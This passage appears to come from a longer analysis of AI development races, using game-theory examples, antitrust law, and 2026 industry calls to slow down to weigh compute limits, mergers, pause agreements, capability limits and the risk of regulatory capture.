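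A small example shows why. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it first, and a catastrophe costs every company 100. The companies are equally large. Each one's chance of being first is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe equals the share of its resources that it spends on safety. A company that moves resources from safety to speed wins more often, but with a more dangerous AGI. With *n* companies, a prize of *V* and a loss of *D*, the gain and the added danger balance when each company spends this share on speed:

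(*n* − 1) × *V* / ((*n* − 1) × *V* + *n* × (*V* + *D*)).

| Companies | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

With four or more companies, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the example, if one of four companies dropped out, the other three would still create a 25% risk, so the company that left would expect to lose 25. If it stays in, it expects to lose only 9, because it might win. Dziuda says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would explain how an executive can warn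 sincerely about AI while spending billions to build it.

### Compute limits, promises and public projects

Many proposals for slowing AI would limit how much computing power each company can use. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer only when the number of companies is below the critical number, and less safe above it. A limit on compute can therefore make AGI less safe when there are few companies.

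The example follows the same pattern when companies discount the future. Suppose they do so at 10% a year, and a company that spent everything on speed would take a year on average to reach AGI. If a limit cut every company's compute by 90%, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 21% to 24% with two companies, but fall from 28% to 27% with five. With two companies, each expects to gain from AGI, so when they lose compute they put a larger share of the rest into speed. With five, each expects to lose from AGI, so delay benefits them.

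These changes are small, and the limit would also delay AGI. With two companies, the average wait would grow from about 2 years to 21. If other people used that time to make AI safer, their work could easily reduce the risk by more than the three extra points.

A believable promise to be careful can help both the company that makes it and its rival. Suppose again that delay carries no penalty, and one of two companies commits to spending only 10% on speed. Its rival then does best to cut its share from 20% to 15%, partly because losing to a careful company is less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls to 13%. The careful company can expect a payoff of 22 instead of 20, and its rival can expect 38. But once the rival has slowed, the first company would do better to raise its share to 18%, so the promise works only if it is hard to break.

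A government could also build AGI itself and put safety first. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. In the example, the effect on risk depends on whether the project replaces a private company or adds a competitor. If a public project that spent 10% on speed replaced one of the two companies, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 20% to 13%. If it competed with both companies, each company would raise its share spent on speed to 22% to keep up, and the risk would stay at about 20%. A government that feared losing to China also might not keep its project cautious.

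### A model in which two rivals are the worst number

Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about extra rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that paper's model, every company ends up with a product, and loosening a product's safety restrictions makes it more competitive. Whether a catastrophe happens depends only on the least careful company. A single company has no one to race against. Companies can be most reckless when there are two of them, and adding more makes them more careful.

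This happens because a small advantage matters less when there are many rivals. If a company makes its product 10% stronger, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4% against one equal rival, but only from 10% to 10.9% against nine. The catastrophe it risks is equally bad in both cases. This result holds only if the prize is small compared with the loss. In Polborn's formula, if winning is worth more than avoiding the catastrophe, going from two companies to three increases the temptation to loosen restrictions.

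Polborn's model also leaves out the risk each new company adds through its own mistakes. If ten equally careful companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be almost 10%. I therefore think extra frontier companies probably add risk, as they also do in Gan's model by making the race faster. But the disagreement between the models is a good reason not to approve a merger based on just one of them.

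### What fewer companies would cost

Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support that gives the remaining ones room to work on safety. In the example, going from four companies to two would cut the chance of catastrophe by about 7 percentage points. But customers would probably pay more, and fewer independent teams would look for faults in each other's models. A government that depended on one or two suppliers would also find it harder to discipline them.

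The worst outcome would be a company, or a government that controlled it, using its AI to take lasting power over everybody else. If merging four companies into two raised the chance of that by 10 percentage points, the merger would be worthwhile only if such a seizure of power was less than about 70% as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody can estimate these figures well. Mergers are also hard to reverse, whereas companies can let a safety agreement lapse. If four companies could bind themselves to spend only 20% on speed, they would get the same reduction in risk and could still compete on price and quality.

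### Which agreements antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Others are illegal "per se", meaning that the court won't consider the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output, and a joint pause is an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

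Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results.

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. A signed pact carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. Felstead points out that the commitments, inspections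 and penalties that would keep companies to a pause would also prove an illegal agreement.

A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. If companies agreed to a three-month pause that cost customers $5 billion, they could owe $15 billion. Customers and state governments can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause. Felstead adds that a law requiring companies to stop at a certain level of danger would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

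Fear of such cases also seems to discourage milder cooperation. Chris Meserole, head of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In late 2024 the government had withdrawn its general guidelines on how competitors may collaborate. Still, antitrust law can't be the only obstacle. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

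### What makes cooperation likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield named five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate with others on safety: it trusts the others to do their part, it values the result if everybody does, it loses little if it cooperates and others don't, it gains little by cheating while others cooperate, and it expects to suffer if nobody cooperates.

In the two-company game from the chapter on race models, trust isn't enough to make a company careful, because being fast gives it a higher payoff whatever it expects its rival to do. If inspectors catch cheating early, and this cuts the payoff for being fast against a careful rival from 64 to 40, a company will be careful when it is at least 73% sure its rival will be too. If early detection also lets a careful company recover, raising its payoff against a fast rival from 4 to 14, it only needs to be 50% sure.

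Askell and colleagues recommended that companies work together on shared safety problems, open more of their development to outside oversight, and correct mistaken beliefs about one another's intentions. Companies can do much of this without agreeing to withhold anything from customers.

### The proposed antitrust exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with a matching bill in the House. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit AI development, testing or release to reduce those risks. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, theft by hostile countries, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself dangerously.

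Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they are addressing and what they will restrict, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce that risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of their actions serving another purpose. The department could also ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the overall risk, perhaps by letting a more careless company take the lead.

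Advisers to the bill's sponsors, writing in Just Security, think these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. They compare the bill to a 2015 law that gave similar protection to companies sharing information about cyberattacks. But a pause nearly always has other effects, such as saving money or preserving the leader's position, so cautious lawyers may doubt they could prove it had only one purpose. The notices would also be secret, so the public and smaller rivals would struggle to spot misuse.

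The bill would do no more than permit agreements. In the two-company game, a company that promises restraint still gains 18 by breaking its promise. The companies would have to write a penalty larger than 18 into their contract, and somebody would have to check that they complied.

### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed its direction within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He says researchers can learn far more from current models, so another year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

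Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including an office and a company laptop, so they could inspect training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

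The evaluators could help with the second step, because secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down.

In November Amodei proposed that Congress write speed limits and pacing into law, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The speed limits would prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

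### A limit on how capable AI may become

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human capabilities improved (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding.

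A limit needs a measure that every company accepts. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words that came next, its perplexity on them would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. An auditor could run the same calculation on every company's model.

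Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Companies would then keep racing through training that the limit didn't measure. Secret tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to game, but companies would have to trust whoever wrote and ran them.

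A limit would also affect companies unequally. The leader would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up, unless it could prove that its safeguards were ready. If all the companies instead slowed to the same pace, the leader could stay ahead. Companies may therefore disagree about how to slow down even if they all want to.

### Regulatory capture

Many economists are suspicious when an industry's leading companies ask for rules. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $10 each and earns two companies $500 million each. No customer will spend a week fighting over $10, but the companies can spend millions on lobbying. Stigler observed that an industry benefits especially from rules that keep out newcomers. For example, the US agency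 that controlled airline routes had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

Safety rules can keep out newcomers if they cost every company the same amount. If an audit cost $100 million, Anthropic could cover it with little more than half a day's sales at its third-quarter rate, while a company with $50 million in annual revenue could not afford it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would lead people to accuse Anthropic of wanting to lock in its dominance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it.

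Bueno de Mesquita offers another explanation in the UChicago Harris article. Companies may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. This motive is also self-interested, but it doesn't depend on keeping anyone out of the market.

On the night of the September calls, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." But in the two-company game, slowing down alone cuts a company's payoff from 20 to 4. A company that sincerely wanted a common rule would therefore refuse the dare, just as a company that wanted protection from newcomers would.

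The terms a company asks for are better evidence of whether it wants relief from the race. If it does, it needs rules that bind both itself and its closest rivals, but has little reason to burden small companies that aren't near the frontier. It should accept inspectors it doesn't choose, and sign a promise to slow down that takes effect when its rivals sign too. According to Felstead, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. That is weaker than a signed promise, but it is the right kind of offer. Journalists could also compare what a company says in public with the amendments it requests in private. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of contradicting its public statements by lobbying to weaken safety bills.

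Martin notes that AI stocks fell the week of the September calls. If investors had thought the calls would protect the leading companies from competition, those companies' value should have risen. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares yet, and chip companies would lose from a slowdown whatever its motive.

A company can want both relief from the race and protection from competition, and lawmakers don't need to know which it wants more. They can exempt companies that are far from the frontier, as New York does for those with less than $500 million in revenue, and charge for audits in proportion to sales. A company that only wanted relief from the race would have little reason to object to these measures.
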